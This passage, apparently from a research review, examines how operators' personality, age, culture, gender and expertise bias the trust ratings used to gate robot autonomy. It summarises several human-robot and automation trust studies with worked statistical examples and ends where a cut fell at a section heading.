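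The result is a good reason for caution, though some of the failures are marginal. Each pair of countries went through five tests, and 10 of the 50 tests failed, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. Three pairs failed only on overall trust, and only narrowly. The samples also differed in age, so some of the apparent differences between countries could be differences between age groups. Of the 133 Brazilians, 93 were between 18 and 24, compared with 2 of the 109 Singaporeans. Brazil and Singapore still passed when compared with each other, so age can't be the whole explanation. The study didn't test whether the scale works the same way across ages.

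Countries may also differ in how sensitive people's trust is to a robot's qualities. In the same data, perceived competence had a weight of 0.41 in Singaporeans' trust and 0.13 in Malaysians', while benevolence had weights of 0.13 and 0.40. Most such differences between the countries were not statistically significant. If this difference is real, subtracting a national average wouldn't correct for it, because the same improvement in a robot would still raise trust by different amounts in the two countries.

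Invariance matters most for corrections that use other people's data. Regressing out propensity assumes that a score of 4 means the same thing for everyone. Inversion doesn't need this assumption if each operator does the practice tasks, because $b$ and $s$ then already reflect any national tendency in how that operator answers.

### Anchoring vignettes

Inversion removes A's leniency but doesn't show whether A trusts machines more than B does or only gives higher numbers. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to tell these apart. Survey respondents rate themselves and also imaginary people described in short vignettes. Everyone reads the same vignettes, so differences in how respondents rate the imaginary people show differences in how they use the scale.

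The vignettes for a robot might describe three operators. Ruth checks every action the robot takes, Piotr looks in every few minutes, and Dana leaves it alone for the whole shift. Suppose A rates the three operators' trust at 50, 75 and 95, and B rates it at 30, 58 and 80. A's rating of their own trust, 78, falls between Piotr and Dana, and so does B's, 61, so the two probably trust the robot to a similar degree but use the scale differently. If B had rated the vignettes as A did, B's 61 would fall between Ruth and Piotr, and B would really be more wary than A.

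King and colleagues offer two corrections. The simpler one replaces a rating with its position among the vignettes, and the other uses a statistical model that makes the survey cheaper to run. Both assume that people understand the vignettes in the same way, which may not be true here. An experienced rescuer might think that checking on the robot every few minutes is reckless, while a beginner might think it is fussy.

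No robot whose autonomy depends on operator trust appears to have used anchoring vignettes. They would suit a designer who wants to correct for differences in how operators use the rating scale but keep real differences in wariness, for example because wary operators cancel the robot's actions. They would not be enough if autonomy is supposed to depend only on the robot's competence, because the corrected scores would still reflect the operator's wariness.

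### Adjusting by age or nationality

A company with no calibration data might add points to the scores of a group that tends to rate robots low. The aim would be reasonable, but a group average predicts an individual's baseline poorly.

Suppose two equally large groups of operators differ in average leniency by 7.5 points, and leniency has a standard deviation of 15 within each group. Adding 7.5 points to everyone in the stricter group makes the averages equal but removes only 6% of the variance in leniency. About 31% of the stricter group were already more lenient than the average member of the other group. The adjustment further inflates the scores these operators give their robots, so their gates may open for robots that aren't good enough.

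It also means that two people who give the same robot the same rating can get different levels of autonomy from it because of their nationality or age. That would be hard to justify to either of them when practice tasks could measure each person's own $b$ and $s$. The size of the adjustment for nationality is also uncertain. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas could not confidently compare full scores for seven of their ten pairs of countries, so a gap in average scores wouldn't show how many points to add.

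Group data is better used to check the gate. A company can compare how often the gate opens for older and younger operators of equally reliable robots, and look for the cause if the rates differ.

### Losing what an expert knows

B may rate the robot low because of something B knows. Suppose the company measured the robot's reliability of 80 in clear air, but 30% of real calls involve smoke, where it succeeds only half the time. Its reliability on real calls is then

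$$0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 50 = 71.$$

B has seen it struggle in smoke and takes 9 points off its reliability when rating it, including during the practice tasks. B's ratings then follow

$$T = 11.3 + 0.7(R - 9) = 5 + 0.7R,$$

where $R$ is the reliability in clear air. Calibration finds $b = 5$ and can't tell that 6.3 points of B's apparent strictness are knowledge about smoke. Inversion turns B's 61 into 80. If the company requires a reliability of 75, the corrected gate opens when it should stay closed. The uncorrected gate, at 70, was closed.

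Corrections fitted to an operator's past ratings remove whatever is constant in them, whether it is temperament or expertise. If B gave separate ratings for clear air and smoke, subtracting a common baseline would preserve the difference between them. Asking about specific conditions is therefore a better way to preserve expertise than leaving one overall rating uncorrected, which would also preserve everyone's temperament.

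### Leaving the ratings out

Saeidi and Wang calculate trust from "objective and unbiased measures", so their gate has no rating to correct. Wang explained in a 2017 presentation that they took this approach because improper trust leads to disproportionate autonomy, which harms performance and adds to the operator's workload.

A formula from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Model of Robot Trust in Human Co-worker for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, shows what computed trust can look like. They use it for a robot's trust in a person, and calculate the person's performance $p$ from sensor data:

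$$T_n = \frac{\sum_k \beta^k p_{n-k}}{\sum_k \beta^k}.$$

This is an average of past performance that gives recent performance more weight if $\beta$ is below 1. The same formula could summarize a robot's performance, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, the result would average 0.8 whether operator A or B was in charge.

The designer's judgment still affects the result. If a robot succeeds twice and then fails, its score is 0.63 with $\beta = 0.9$ and 0.43 with $\beta = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues also point out that existing models of people's trust in robots, including one by Saeidi, use subjective questionnaires to set their parameters. "Unbiased" is therefore too strong a word for such models. But if the parameters are the same for everyone, any bias in them doesn't cause a difference between A and B.

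Differences in skill can still affect the allocation. Wang and colleagues describe a model by Saeidi in which an operator does best when neither idle nor overworked:

$$p = (p^+ - p^-)\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\right)^{1-\beta} + p^-.$$

Here $r$ is a running measure of the share of time the operator has been in control, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are that operator's best and worst performance, and $\beta$ is now the value of $r$ at which performance peaks, which is higher for easier tasks. If an operator's performance ranges from 60% to 95% and peaks at $r = 0.5$, it falls to 81% at $r = 0.9$. So it can make sense to give the robot more to do even when the operator is the better driver.

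Saeidi and Wang also designed an algorithm that gradually guides the operator towards a better division of work. For an operator like B, it would change how much work they hand over instead of correcting a score. Saeidi and Wang tested the algorithm only in simulations, so it is unclear whether a wary person would follow its guidance.

### What a perfect correction leaves

If a company knew $b$ and $s$ exactly, inverting a rating would give

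$$\hat{R} = R + \frac{e}{s}.$$

The correction would remove everything specific to the operator except the noise, leaving an estimate of the robot's reliability. The company could also get that estimate by testing the robot, and it already needs robots of known reliability to calibrate its operators.

If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, an estimate of its success rate from $n$ test runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$. With rating noise of 5 points, one perfectly corrected rating from A is as precise as 23 test runs, and one from B is as precise as 31. A rating from the operator with $s = 0.1$ is less precise than a single run.

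Even these figures overstate how informative the ratings are, because they assume that the operator knows the robot's true reliability. An operator who has only watched 20 runs can't know more about the robot's success rate than a log of those runs contains. If the robot keeps a log, a corrected rating provides the same information with more noise.

A robot may also be able to estimate its own chance of success in its current situation. Roehr and Shi propose in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes* that a robot use this kind of estimate to control its autonomy. The estimate could respond faster than an operator's trust, but a robot that doesn't recognize smoke as a problem would stay confident while operating in smoke.

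People judge more than a robot's reliability. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, separates a person's trust from the automation's measurable trustworthiness, which includes its usefulness, its robustness to changes in the task, and how clearly it shows what it will do next. If B rates the robot low because it never signals its next move, inversion attributes the low rating to B's strictness even though the robot has a real fault. Which qualities matter depends on the job. In Sheridan's example of an automatic shutdown system in a nuclear plant, statistical reliability is critical and almost nothing else matters. A gate for such a system should use test results, regardless of how much its operators trust it.

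Operators may know something the tests missed, which is the strongest reason to keep asking them for ratings. A company could set the robot's autonomy from tests and logs, then compare each corrected rating with the tested reliability. If B's rating fell from 61 to 54, the corrected score would fall from 80 to 70. One such rating could easily be noise, which has a standard deviation of about 7 points in the corrected scores. Four such ratings in a row would be good evidence that something had changed, and a reason to ask B what it was.

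B's knowledge about smoke would never trigger this alert, because it has lowered all of B's ratings from the start. To find out about it, the company would have to ask B or test the robot in smoke.

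## How far personality, age, culture and expertise shift trust in the same system

The worked examples used standard deviations of 15 points for operators' leniency and 10 points for their robots' reliability. Researchers can measure how much people actually differ by showing many of them the same machine and comparing how much they trust it.

Studies measure trust on many different scales, so their results are easiest to compare in standard deviations of trust. If two groups' average ratings differ by 8 points and the standard deviation is 16 points, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations. For a trait such as propensity, studies usually report a correlation, $r$. People one standard deviation above average on the trait differ from people one below it by about $2r$ standard deviations of trust, so a correlation of 0.2 means a gap of 0.4. If the standard deviation is again 16 points, Maria's and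 Jonas's ratings are 1.25 standard deviations apart.

### Perceptions of the same screener

In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with help from an automatic screener. The students' perceptions of the screener explained 52% of the variance in their trust, beyond what the screener's actual characteristics explained.

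The 52% is the share of variance in trust explained by perceptions of the screener, not by propensity. Two students might perceive the same screener differently because one of them missed an error. A student who already trusts the screener, for whatever reason, may also describe it more favourably. Suppose propensity has a correlation of 0.3 with perceptions and affects trust only through them. Perceptions that explain 52% of the variance have a correlation of about 0.72 with trust, so propensity's correlation with trust would be 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.22, and it would explain about 5% of the variance.

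*Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the experiment as showing that dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in the screener, particularly early on, when people had little other information to judge it by.

An earlier experiment with a very similar task found less evidence that personality matters. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005), who later published as Merritt, gave 253 undergraduates the option of using an automatic luggage screener. Extraversion and conscientiousness had no significant effect on whether students used the screener or how they monitored it, but trusting and liking the screener did. The two results can both be right, because one concerns an attitude and the other behaviour. In a medical screening task, *Can I get a second opinion?* likewise found that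 people's characteristics predicted their trust in the automation but not their use of it.

### People compared with machines

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) pooled 30 studies that compared groups or conditions and 16 that reported correlations. It separated factors related to the person from those related to the automation.

| Source of the difference | Average gap between groups or conditions | Average correlation with trust |
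|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Measured by gaps in trust, the person's characteristics matter almost as much as the machine's. In the correlations, however, the machine's characteristics explain about 17% of the variance in trust and the person's about 3%.

The two columns probably disagree because their results depend on what researchers chose to compare. An experiment that compares reliabilities of 95% and 50% will find a bigger gap in trust than one that compares 95% and 85%. A correlation with age will be small in a sample of students, who are nearly all the same age. As with the varied fleet, the relative influence of person and machine depends on how much the people and the machines differ, so a company can't apply a ratio from the literature to its own operators and robots.

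"The person" is also a much wider category than trust propensity. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a later meta-analysis of 65 articles, divides it into people's characteristics and their abilities. Both significantly predicted trust in AI, as did the AI's performance, its other attributes, and the context, but significance doesn't show which matters most. The more worrying result for a trust gate is that some predictors, such as anthropomorphism (how humanlike the AI seems), had nothing to do with performance. If that effect carries over to robots, a manufacturer could get its robot through more trust gates by making it seem more humanlike, even if it performed no better.

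Research on robots offers less evidence about how people's characteristics affect trust. According to Gallimore and colleagues, a 2011 meta-analysis found that the robot's performance was the most important predictor of trust, but it could draw on far fewer studies of people's characteristics.

### Personality

Most personality studies use the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability).

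*Decision-making with a Humanoid Robot Partner*, by Elson, Merino and Derrick, reports one of the better-controlled tests. Students imagined being stranded in a desert and ranked a few items by how useful they would be for survival. They then worked on the ranking with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper appeared to work out its own answers but always gave the ranking that survival experts had drawn up, so everyone got equally good advice. The students believed they would lose course credit if they did badly.

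Among the 97 students in the analysis, trust in the robot correlated at −0.28 with openness, 0.17 with propensity to trust, and between −0.09 and 0.04 with the other four traits. Openness and propensity to trust together explained 12% of the variance in trust.

The result for openness would remain significant after a correction for testing five traits, but its direction is uncertain. In the paper's abstract, open people appear to trust the robot more, but in its results section they trust it less. The paper also describes a questionnaire answer of 1 as strong agreement, which would reverse the usual scale. The result for propensity is weaker. It reached significance only on a one-tailed test, and the questionnaire measured trust in other people, so the result may understate the effect of a propensity to trust machines. The coefficient of 0.34 for Karg, Jäger and Asprion's bank employees was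 for propensity to trust machines.

Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues also used Pepper in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, and found no effect of personality on trust. Their 33 participants visited a house where the robot asked them to show identification, feed a cat, play Sudoku and dance. The researchers told some participants that the robot was autonomous and others that a person was controlling it, but a person controlled it every time to keep its behaviour consistent.

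None of the Big Five traits was significantly related to how people saw the robot Pepper, but their existing attitudes towards robots were. People who worried more about robots' influence on society felt more discomfort with Pepper (a correlation of 0.50) and saw it as less warm (−0.44). The pattern was similar but slightly weaker for people who were anxious about interacting with robots.

Fallahi and colleagues conclude that attitudes may matter more for trust than the robot's apparent autonomy does. But the significant correlations they report are all with warmth and discomfort, not with their trust questionnaire, and someone can find a robot cold and still expect it to do its job. Their null result for personality is also weak evidence, because a study of 33 people has only about a one in five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. The result is compatible with effects of the size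 that Elson and colleagues found for propensity.

Two further studies used a video instead of a live robot. One of them, *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust* (Lyons, Nam and colleagues, 2020), showed 316 people the same two-minute film of a security robot using a non-lethal device on a visitor. Trust in the robot varied with how agreeable people were, after controlling for other traits.

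So extraversion was related to trust in the luggage study, openness in the desert study and agreeableness in the security study. It could be that different situations bring out different traits, which is the explanation that Elson and colleagues favour. It could also be that the effects are small and that each study picked up whichever trait happened to stand out in its sample. Esterwood et al. (2021) note that several reviews have found inconsistent links between personality and acceptance of robots. A designer who wanted to set a robot's starting autonomy from a personality test wouldn't know which trait to use. (Traits might still help to predict how trust changes over time, which Chung and Yang examined.)

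### Expecting machines to be perfect

Lyons and colleagues also measured the perfect automation schema, which consists of the expectation that automated systems perform almost perfectly and the all-or-none belief that a system is broken if it makes a single error. Both beliefs were related to trust in the security robot, separately from agreeableness. Gallimore and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which people with higher expectations trusted machines more.

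These beliefs are more useful to a designer than the Big Five because they correspond to parts of a trust model. High expectations should raise an operator's baseline trust, and all-or-none beliefs should raise the failure weight in Guo and Yang's model. Expectations may also affect sensitivity. According to *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), earlier studies suggest that expectations could explain why the same change in a machine's capabilities alters some people's trust a lot and other people's hardly at all.

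A single rating of a video can't confirm any of this, because the viewers saw one encounter go wrong and didn't see the robot recover.

### Gender

Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a security robot that lets two visitors through a checkpoint and dazzles a third with a strobe light. The video leaves it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault. Women trusted the robot more than men did, with average ratings of 3.89 and 3.39, a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations. Women also rated its ability and benevolence higher, but not its integrity.

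Everyone saw the same robot do the same thing, so the difference came from the viewers. But the difference between women and men may be specific to this film, in which all three visitors were men and the robot had a male voice. The researchers acknowledge that male viewers could more easily imagine being the one dazzled.

Other results differ. Gallimore and colleagues describe an experiment in which men reported more trust in a robot adviser than women did, and Fallahi and colleagues found no significant gender difference in trust. Even in the security study, women and men were overall about equally keen to see such robots in public places or on military sites. It would be hard to justify adjusting a gate for gender when the difference changes direction from one robot to another.

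### Age and military training

*Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) compared students, cadets at the US Military Academy, and adults with an average age of about 70. The 146 participants read 16 short stories about everyday technology. In one, a woman with a new pacemaker returns to her normal life without trouble. In another, a rancher's weather radio warns him of a storm 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the character should trust the technology.

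Half the stories described technology that had worked well, and the other half described technology that had failed. Half of the devices only gave information, and the other half made decisions or took action.

| Group | Reliable | Unreliable | Gives information | Decides or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

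Averaged over all the stories, the groups' trust ratings barely differed. Older adults gave 5.0 and students 4.6, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. But the groups differed greatly in how sensitive their trust was to reliability. Students trusted unreliable devices 2.1 points less than reliable ones, while the older adults and cadets trusted both about equally. Older adults therefore trusted reliable devices less than students did and unreliable ones much more. Because age affected sensitivity more than leniency, subtracting a fixed number of points from older operators' ratings would not correct for the main difference.

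Researchers often attribute older people's overtrust to declining working memory, which makes faults harder to notice. That can't fully explain the results here, because the stories spelled out what went wrong and the cadets, who were about 19, showed the same pattern. Pak and colleagues suggest that military culture teaches people to trust their teammates and that cadets treat automation as a teammate.

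Cadets also trusted technology much less when it decided or acted by itself. This could cause problems for a trust gate, which lets a robot act once the operator's trust is high enough. Rescaled from 1–7 to 0–100, the cadets' average trust was 80 for devices that inform and 42 for devices that act. With a threshold of 70, a robot that had only given such a cadet information would be allowed to act, then lose that permission once the cadet's trust fell. The gate might keep opening and closing even though the robot hadn't changed.

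These effects are large, but they shouldn't be taken as estimates for robot operators. Nobody used the devices. Each story was about a different device, so the reliable and unreliable devices differed in more than reliability. If older adults happened to like the devices that failed in the stories, they would look insensitive to failure. The cadets had chosen a military career, so their answers may reflect who joins as much as the effects of training.

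The study also shows how a general questionnaire can miss differences like these. The three groups had nearly the same average scores on a measure of how complacent people are about common kinds of automation (51.5, 51.6 and 50.6 on a scale from 16 to 80).

### Culture, before and after using the system

Surveys often compare how much people in different countries trust AI or automation in general, but a trust gate requires a measure of operators' trust in the system they are using. The five-country survey by Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas, for example, covered facial recognition for policing, which other people operate.

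Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, measured people's trust in automation in general and their trust in a specific system. They recruited 120 students at one university in each of the US, Taiwan and Turkey. None had supervised drones before. The students first rated their general trust in automation. They then trained for 20 minutes and supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions, one with a light workload and one with a heavy one. An automated target finder marked possible targets in the drones' images, and students rated their trust in it after each session. The target finder was 80% reliable for half the students and 60% reliable for the other half.

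On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' general trust averaged 3.69 in the US, 3.48 in Taiwan and 3.26 in Turkey. Country accounted for about 8% of the variance, and the gap between the US and Turkey was about 0.74 standard deviations. The researchers had developed the questionnaire with people from all three countries, which reduces the risk that the students merely used the scale differently.

The gap was smaller once people had used the system. Country accounted for 5% of the variance in trust in the target finder under the light workload and 2% under the heavy one. The largest gaps between countries were about 0.5 and 0.3 standard deviations, respectively. The American and Taiwanese students gave similar ratings, and the Turkish students still gave the lowest. The general and specific questionnaires have different items, so the change may not be due only to experience. But the change still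 fits the idea that disposition matters most when people have little other information.

The content of the questions made an even bigger difference. The general questionnaire had separate sections on how well automation performs, how it works, and the context in which people use it.

| Section | US | Taiwan | Turkey | Variance due to country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 | 2% |
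| Process | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 | 27% |
| Task context | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 | 9% |

The three groups had very similar expectations of how well automation would perform and disagreed mostly about its process. A gate based only on these students' performance expectations would have given robots in all three groups almost the same autonomy, while one based on the overall score would have given the Turkish students' robots less. The bank survey is a reason for caution, because propensity was strongly linked to perceived performance in that sample.

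In all three countries, students given an 80% reliable target finder trusted it more than students given a 60% reliable one, but only by about 0.33 standard deviations overall. Differences in trust between countries after students had used the system were about as large, and they were larger under the light workload.

Chien and colleagues explain the differences with a theory that divides cultures by the source of a person's sense of worth. In "dignity" cultures such as the US, worth comes from within, and people tend to trust others until they have a reason not to. In "honor" cultures such as Turkey, people have to claim and defend their worth, and trust forms slowly. The results fit the theory's prediction about initial trust, but with only one country of each type, the study can't rule out other differences between the countries as the cause. Americans also aren't always the more trusting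 group, since they trusted less than the Indian participants in the experiment described earlier.

A gate that inferred operators' trust from behaviour instead of from their own reports could also misjudge the Turkish students. Before accepting or rejecting the target finder's suggestion, students could check a sharper image. The Turkish students trusted the target finder least but checked only 42% of the time, compared with 48% for the Americans and 51% for the Taiwanese. If a designer assumed that people check more when they trust less, the gate would rate the least trusting group as the most trusting.

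### Expertise and familiarity

The studies with the best control over the machine can't show how expertise affects trust, because their participants had none. Chien and colleagues' students were new to drones. Elson and colleagues chose a desert survival task partly because their students were unlikely to know anything about it. Using novices makes sense for isolating the effect of personality, but it leaves out people like Jonas. The cadets come closest to a professional group in these experiments, but they were teenagers answering questions about pacemakers and online banking.

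Experience in a field and experience with a particular system can affect trust in opposite ways. Years of rescue work may lower an operator's trust in a robot, as they may have for Jonas, while months of using that robot without trouble will probably raise it. The same person often has both kinds of experience.

The two can hide each other in a company's data. Suppose that each standard deviation of experience in rescue work lowers trust by 5 points, each standard deviation of hours with the robot raises it by 5, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who looks only at experience in rescue work will find an effect of

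$$-5 + 0.8 \times 5 = -1 \text{ point}$$

and may conclude that expertise doesn't matter. Recording years in the job and hours with the robot separately would show that it does.

Familiarity doesn't always raise trust. Pak and colleagues draw on an earlier survey in which older adults were about equally unfamiliar with transport automation and health technology. In the story experiment, however, older adults rated their trust in transport automation at 6.3 out of 7 and in health technology at 3.8. The researchers suggest that people may overtrust transport automation because they don't understand how it works. Older adults are also somewhat more familiar with health technology than younger people are, and may trust it little because they know its limits.

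These explanations are guesses, because the study didn't measure how familiar participants were with the devices. They do suggest that a designer would learn more by asking operators to name the conditions in which the robot fails, since hours of use don't show whether an operator has learned them.

### Which differences could change a gate

The table puts the main differences on one scale. For traits, it compares people one standard deviation above average with people one standard deviation below. The last column converts each difference to points on a 100-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 16.

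| Difference | Study | Experience with the system | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 80% or 60%, for comparison | Chien and colleagues | Used it | 0.33 | 5 |
| Country, trust in automation in general | Chien and colleagues | None | 0.74 | 12 |
| Country, light workload | Chien and colleagues | Used it | 0.5 | 8 |
| Country, heavy workload | Chien and colleagues | Used it | 0.3 | 5 |
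| Propensity to trust machines | Karg and colleagues | Not used for work | 0.68 | 11 |
| Propensity to trust people | Elson and colleagues | Used it | 0.34 | 5 |
| Openness | Elson and colleagues | Used it | 0.55 | 9 |
| Gender | Gallimore and colleagues | Watched a video | 0.34 | 5 |
| Students or older adults, reliable devices | Pak and colleagues | Read stories | 0.38 | 6 |
| Students or older adults, unreliable devices | Pak and colleagues | Read stories | 0.76 | 12 |
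| Students or cadets, devices that act | Pak and colleagues | Read stories | 0.59 | 9 |

These differences are all smaller than the 20 points between Maria and Jonas. If trust is normally distributed and the threshold lies halfway between two groups' averages, a 5-point gap between those averages means the gate opens for 56% of one group and 44% of the other. With a 12-point gap, it opens for 65% and 35%.

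A fairly large study found a gap in general trust between the US and Turkey that is big enough to matter, though it would mostly affect robots whose starting autonomy is set from a general questionnaire. Propensity to trust machines could matter about as much, but that figure comes from a single survey of one bank's staff. The large gaps for age and military training come from stories, so they are a reason to test older and military operators with a real robot before making its autonomy depend on their trust. Gender and the Big Five are poor bases for any adjustment because their effects are modest or vary between studies.

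Disposition can still affect trust gates even though most of these effects are small, because the effect of reliability was small too. If trust always responded to reliability as weakly as it did with Chien and colleagues' target finder, a 10-percentage-point standard deviation in reliability across a fleet of robots would account for only about 3% of the variance in trust, compared with 29% in the worked example. People who use a robot for longer than two ten-minute sessions may well notice more of its mistakes. Until they do, a gate sensitive enough to react to a 20-point drop in reliability will also react to differences between operators that have nothing to do with the robot.

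## Whether the differences last and whether they change delegation

Operators' dispositions may matter only at first. If Jonas distrusts the rescue robot because he distrusts machines, a few weeks of watching it work should give him better reasons to trust or distrust it. His trust gate would then be unfair only briefly, and roughly right after that. This is the best reply to the objection that trust gates measure the operator, and the luggage-screening and target-finder experiments gave it some support.

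Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, introduced people to TIAGo, a humanoid household robot. It drove towards each person twice, and the person said "stop" when it came uncomfortably close. The 28 people in the analysis rated their trust in the robot before the first approach and after each one. Their propensity to trust automation correlated at 0.42 with their initial trust, 0.40 with their trust after the first approach and 0.20 with their trust after the second.

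Propensity seemed to affect trust after the first approach through initial trust. People with low propensity also felt more anxious before the robot moved, and anxious people initially trusted it less. This effect of propensity can last as long as initial trust does, and initial trust still had a correlation of 0.72 with trust after the second approach.

With only 28 people, the final correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from about −0.19 to 0.53, so propensity may have stopped mattering or may have mattered as much as before. People also learned very little about the robot's competence from two approaches. The correlation between trust and another disposition, negative attitudes towards robots, did not weaken. It was −0.47 for initial trust, and −0.58 and −0.57 for trust after the two approaches.

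### How fast experience takes over

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a much larger test, with software instead of a robot. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant completed ten trials per task, and the order of the tasks varied.

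In each trial, people either gave their own answer or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right on the next trial.

At the start of a task, people's expectations were 8.4 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of trust propensity on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference fell to 7.3 points after adjusting for their knowledge of AI and how much they enjoy thinking hard.

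Those 8.4 points are an average over the starts of all three tasks, and by the second and third tasks people had already watched the same AI for ten or twenty trials. If propensity had mattered only at the start of the first task, its effect there would have been about 25 points. Moving from the bottom of the propensity scale to the top would then have raised expectations by the full 100 points, which is hard to believe. Propensity therefore almost certainly still affected people's expectations when the AI started a new task. Similarly, a robot operator's propensity to trust might affect their expectations whenever the robot gets a new kind of job.

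Within a task, people revised their expectations in the right direction, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues had measured how firmly people held their expectations by asking beforehand what they would expect after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who would go from 60 to 64 after a correct answer, or to 55 after a wrong one, treats her expectation as if it rested on about ten earlier answers. After each new answer, people moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implies, given how firmly they held their expectations.

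Suppose two people differ by one point in trust propensity, so their initial expectations are 8.4 points apart, and each gives their initial expectation as much weight as ten trials. After ten trials, Bayes' rule would halve the gap to 4.2 points. If they adjusted their expectations only half as much, the gap would shrink by a quarter, to 6.3 points.

These were good conditions for learning because, after every trial, people found out whether the AI was right, even when they had answered themselves. An operator whose trust gate is closed may see far fewer results.

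People also seemed to carry their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than average started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as people failing to reset their expectations, but much of it may come from stable differences between people, some of whom expect a lot from AI every time. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief just 0.4 points higher in the next, which was not statistically significant. (This kind of comparison tends to understate carryover when each person contributes only two observations, as they did here.)

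The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test. People started a task about 5 points more optimistic if the AI had been right 90% of the time in their previous task than if it had been right 30% of the time. Some experience therefore carries over, but this 60-percentage-point difference in the AI's accuracy affected the next starting expectation less than a one-point difference in propensity did.

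### People whose trust stays low

*Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports a longer experiment, in which 130 participants each completed 100 ten-second trials. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector searched drone photographs for people. They could check the photographs themselves, but had to leave the joystick task to do so. The detector was between 62% and 70% reliable, depending on the group, and participants rated their trust in it after every trial.

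The researchers fitted Guo and Yang's four-parameter model to each person, then sorted people into three types by their average trust in the detector and how well the model matched their ratings. The model matched the ratings of "Bayesian decision makers", who had fairly high trust, and "disbelievers", who had low trust. It did not match those of "oscillators", whose trust swung too much.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
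|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Trust propensity (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Expectation that automation is near perfect (1–5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 |
| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Joystick score (out of 1,000) | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score (out of 500) | 387 | 402 | 375 |
| Total score (out of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

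About a fifth of the sample were disbelievers, slightly less than the quarter who were skeptical in Liu and colleagues' driving study. Chung and Yang note that disbelievers and oscillators appeared at every level of reliability. This is partly due to the method, because they sorted participants separately at each level with an algorithm set to produce three groups. Still, some people's trust was low on average over 100 trials, so experience doesn't quickly bring everyone to a similar level of trust.

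Whether these people had a low propensity to trust is less clear. Before the experiment, Chung and Yang measured 28 traits. The three types differed significantly on seven of them:

- extraversion
- neuroticism
- intellect, meaning imagination and breadth of interests
- positive mood
- belief in separate roles for men and women
- expecting automation to improve one's performance
- expecting automation to be nearly perfect

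Trust propensity was not among the seven, though its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10. Disbelievers scored about half a standard deviation below Bayesian decision makers. With only 25 disbelievers, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The results for the seven traits also call for caution. With 28 tests at the usual 5% level, one or two would be significant by chance. The researchers corrected for multiple tests when they compared pairs of types on a single trait, but not across the 28 traits. A simple correction across all 28 would require a p-value below 0.0018, and the smallest was 0.008. Seven significant results is more than chance would usually produce, so the types probably differ in personality somehow, but none of the seven differences is reliable on its own.

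Chung and Yang also used the seven traits to predict people's types, and were right 70% of the time. But 91 of the 130 people were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would have been equally accurate. Their method correctly identified some disbelievers and oscillators, so it must have misclassified some of the Bayesian decision makers. They had also chosen the seven traits using everyone's data, including that of the people they later tested the predictions on, which makes the predictions look more accurate than they are. A company shouldn't use a questionnaire like this to decide whose robot starts with less autonomy.

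*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* found the same three types among 45 participants, who guided a soldier through 100 houses while a drone recommended when to send in an armoured robot first. Propensity again narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Together, the two near-significant results are only weak evidence of a modest effect.

Differences in expectations were more consistent. In both studies, disbelievers had significantly lower expectations of automation than either of the other types. Perhaps asking people how well they expect machines to perform is more useful than asking how readily they trust them. But the detector was wrong a third of the time, so low expectations of it were also fairly accurate.

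In the drone experiment, the drone estimated each person's trust and used it to choose its recommendations, assuming that someone with low trust would often do the opposite of what it advised. Disbelievers may therefore have received different advice from everyone else, and some of their distrust could be a response to that advice. A trust gate could have the same problem, because it also makes the robot behave differently with people who distrust it.

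### When distrust changes what people do

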